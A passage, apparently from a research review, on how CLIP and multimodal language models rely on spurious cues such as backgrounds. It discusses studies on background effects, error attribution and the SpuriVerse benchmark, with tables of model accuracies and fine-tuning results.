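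Models trained on ImageNet generally had smaller gaps than CLIP models. A base-sized ImageNet model had a gap of 10.0 points. The comparison favours ImageNet models because the researchers chose the photographs based on a CLIP model's mistakes, so it shows only that the two kinds of model have different weaknesses.

Two later papers question whether the backgrounds cause the gap. Photographs of the same animal in different places also differ in other ways. For example, the easy flamingo photographs show the birds standing in water, while the hard ones show them against the sky, where they are likely to be flying and in an unfamiliar pose.

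Rubinstein and colleagues used a segmentation model, which traces the outlines of objects, to cut out each animal and place it on plain grey. This should have closed the gap if the background were the only cause, but for a large CLIP model the gap fell from 15.0 to 8.5 points. The method also enlarges the animal, which could account for some of the improvement. A second method reduced the gap only from 17.0 to 15.2 points, but it is a weaker test because it marks the animal for the model and leaves the background visible.

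In *Concept Regions Matter*, Agarwal, Karanam and Gandhi (2025) blocked one region of each image at a time to find which contributed most to a wrong answer. They traced 6.2% of the errors on easy photographs and 7.3% of those on hard ones to the background. In most of the errors, the model confused similar animals, such as a jaguar and a cheetah. The base-sized model they tested got 32.1% of the easy photographs and 46.6% of the hard ones wrong, so it made errors traced to the background on about 2.0% of the easy photographs and 3.4% of the hard ones. By this measure, the background explains about a tenth of the gap in error rates between easy and hard photographs, compared with more than two fifths in the grey-background test.

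The lower estimate probably misses some cases, because a savannah background could tip a close decision from jaguar to cheetah even when the animal's coat contributed more to the score. Still, both papers give reason not to attribute the whole gap to reliance on background. A larger model may have a smaller gap partly because it is better at telling similar species apart.

Agarwal and colleagues then built a test that changes an image's background but keeps the object. They took 50 photographs from each of 33 ImageNet classes and used an image-editing model to give every object 20 backgrounds. Accuracy fell by 24 points on average, by more than 50 in some classes and hardly at all in others. Among three CLIP models trained on 2 billion LAION images, accuracy rose slightly with model size, from 59.7% to 61.6%, but the share of errors traced to the background stayed between 16% and 18%. When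 the researchers made the object smaller, that share roughly doubled for most of the 18 models they tested.

They conclude that curated data reduces reliance on the background, but their figures are mixed. With base-sized models that use small patches, curated DataComp data gave a slightly lower share of background errors than OpenAI's data (14.2% against 15.6%). With large patches, the share was higher with DataComp (23.6% against 14.0%).

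### Where larger CLIP models do better

Dreyer, Hufe and colleagues (2025), in *From What to How*, searched four CLIP models for features that contribute unexpectedly strongly to a wrong class. They found more than 220 failures, including confusions between the two meanings of "crane" and errors caused by writing in the image. They then measured how often a model ranks a true example of a class above a misleading image, such as the bird-feeder type of photograph from Neuhaus and colleagues. Larger models did consistently better on this test.

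This could be consistent with the UrbanCars results, because a ranking test measures only whether the true image gets the higher score, while worst-group accuracy also depends on where the boundary between two answers falls. A larger model can rank images better and still predict "truck" too often. The four models also differ in patch size, which affected results in the matched comparisons on UrbanCars.

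Dreyer and colleagues found that zero-shot classification was less prone to spurious correlations than a linear classifier trained on the same model's image features. The linear classifier can learn cues specific to its training dataset. One trained on a medical CLIP model's features to recognise melanoma learned to treat a red tint as evidence against cancer. Adding red to the images lowered its accuracy on melanomas from 80.5% to 59.9%. Randomly varying the tint feature during training reduced this drop from about 21 percentage points to 5.

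Changing a model's design can also make it more robust, without more data. Ranasinghe and colleagues modified CLIP to locate objects better and trained it on at most 134 million image-caption pairs, about a third as many as OpenAI used. They tested it on Waterbirds and report that this made it more robust to misleading backgrounds.

### SpuriVerse

CLIP matches images with short descriptions, whereas multimodal language models answer free-form questions about images, and nobody can list all the cues in their training data. *Escaping the SpuriVerse* therefore started from a model's errors. GPT-4o, then a leading OpenAI model, got 11,225 of 55,911 multiple-choice questions wrong. The researchers asked it which of these errors a spurious correlation could explain. It picked out 1,717, and human reviewers accepted 194 of them. In one example, a person is holding an umbrella in sunshine, and a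 model might wrongly say that it is raining.

To test each suspected cue, they generated ten images with it and ten without, all with the same correct answer. They kept a pattern if the cue lowered accuracy by at least 30 percentage points in at least one of three models, which left 124 patterns. With ten images of each kind, 30 points is a difference of three images, so a few patterns may have passed by chance.

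The benchmark, SpuriVerse, contains the original image and the ten generated images with the cue for each pattern. The researchers tested 15 models, all from early 2025 or before. These are some of the results:

| Model | Original images | Generated images with the cue | Ordinary questions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.2, 11 billion parameters | 37.9% | 42.6% | 73.1% |
| Llama 3.2, 90 billion parameters | 31.5% | 38.1% | 78.2% |
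| Qwen2.5-VL, 7 billion parameters | 33.9% | 42.8% | 79.8% |
| Qwen2.5-VL, 32 billion parameters | 37.9% | 42.4% | 77.6% |
| GPT-4o | 15.3% | 47.0% | 82.7% |
| o3 | 29.0% | 50.0% | 85.5% |
| Guessing | 40.7% | 40.7% | 40.7% |

All 15 models scored below chance on the original images. These scores overstate the models' weakness, because the researchers had selected images that GPT-4o got wrong, and other models probably make many of the same mistakes. The generated images are a better measure, and the best score on them was 51.5%, by o4-mini. In the Llama pair, the larger model did better on ordinary questions and worse on both sets with misleading cues. In the Qwen pair, size made little difference to scores on the generated images.

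Warning GPT-4o about misleading features raised its accuracy on the original images from 16.1% to 41.9%, but lowered it by about two points on ordinary questions.

The fine-tuning described earlier had a larger effect. Training the 7-billion-parameter Qwen model on generated images for 70% of the patterns raised its accuracy on the original images of unseen patterns from 35.2% to 78.4%, but lowered its accuracy on ordinary questions from 81.2% to 67.2%. Training on ordinary questions instead did not improve accuracy on the unseen patterns, so extra training does not explain the improvement. Training on a mixture of the two kinds of data gave 64.8% on unseen patterns and 74.5% on ordinary questions.

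Training on the original images, one per pattern, raised the Qwen model's accuracy on unseen patterns to 45.6% without loss on ordinary questions. The 11-billion-parameter Llama model gained more from the same training, from 41.6% to 59.2%, but lost 7 points on ordinary questions. Each test used about 25 unseen patterns, with one image each, so a difference of a few points amounts to a single image.
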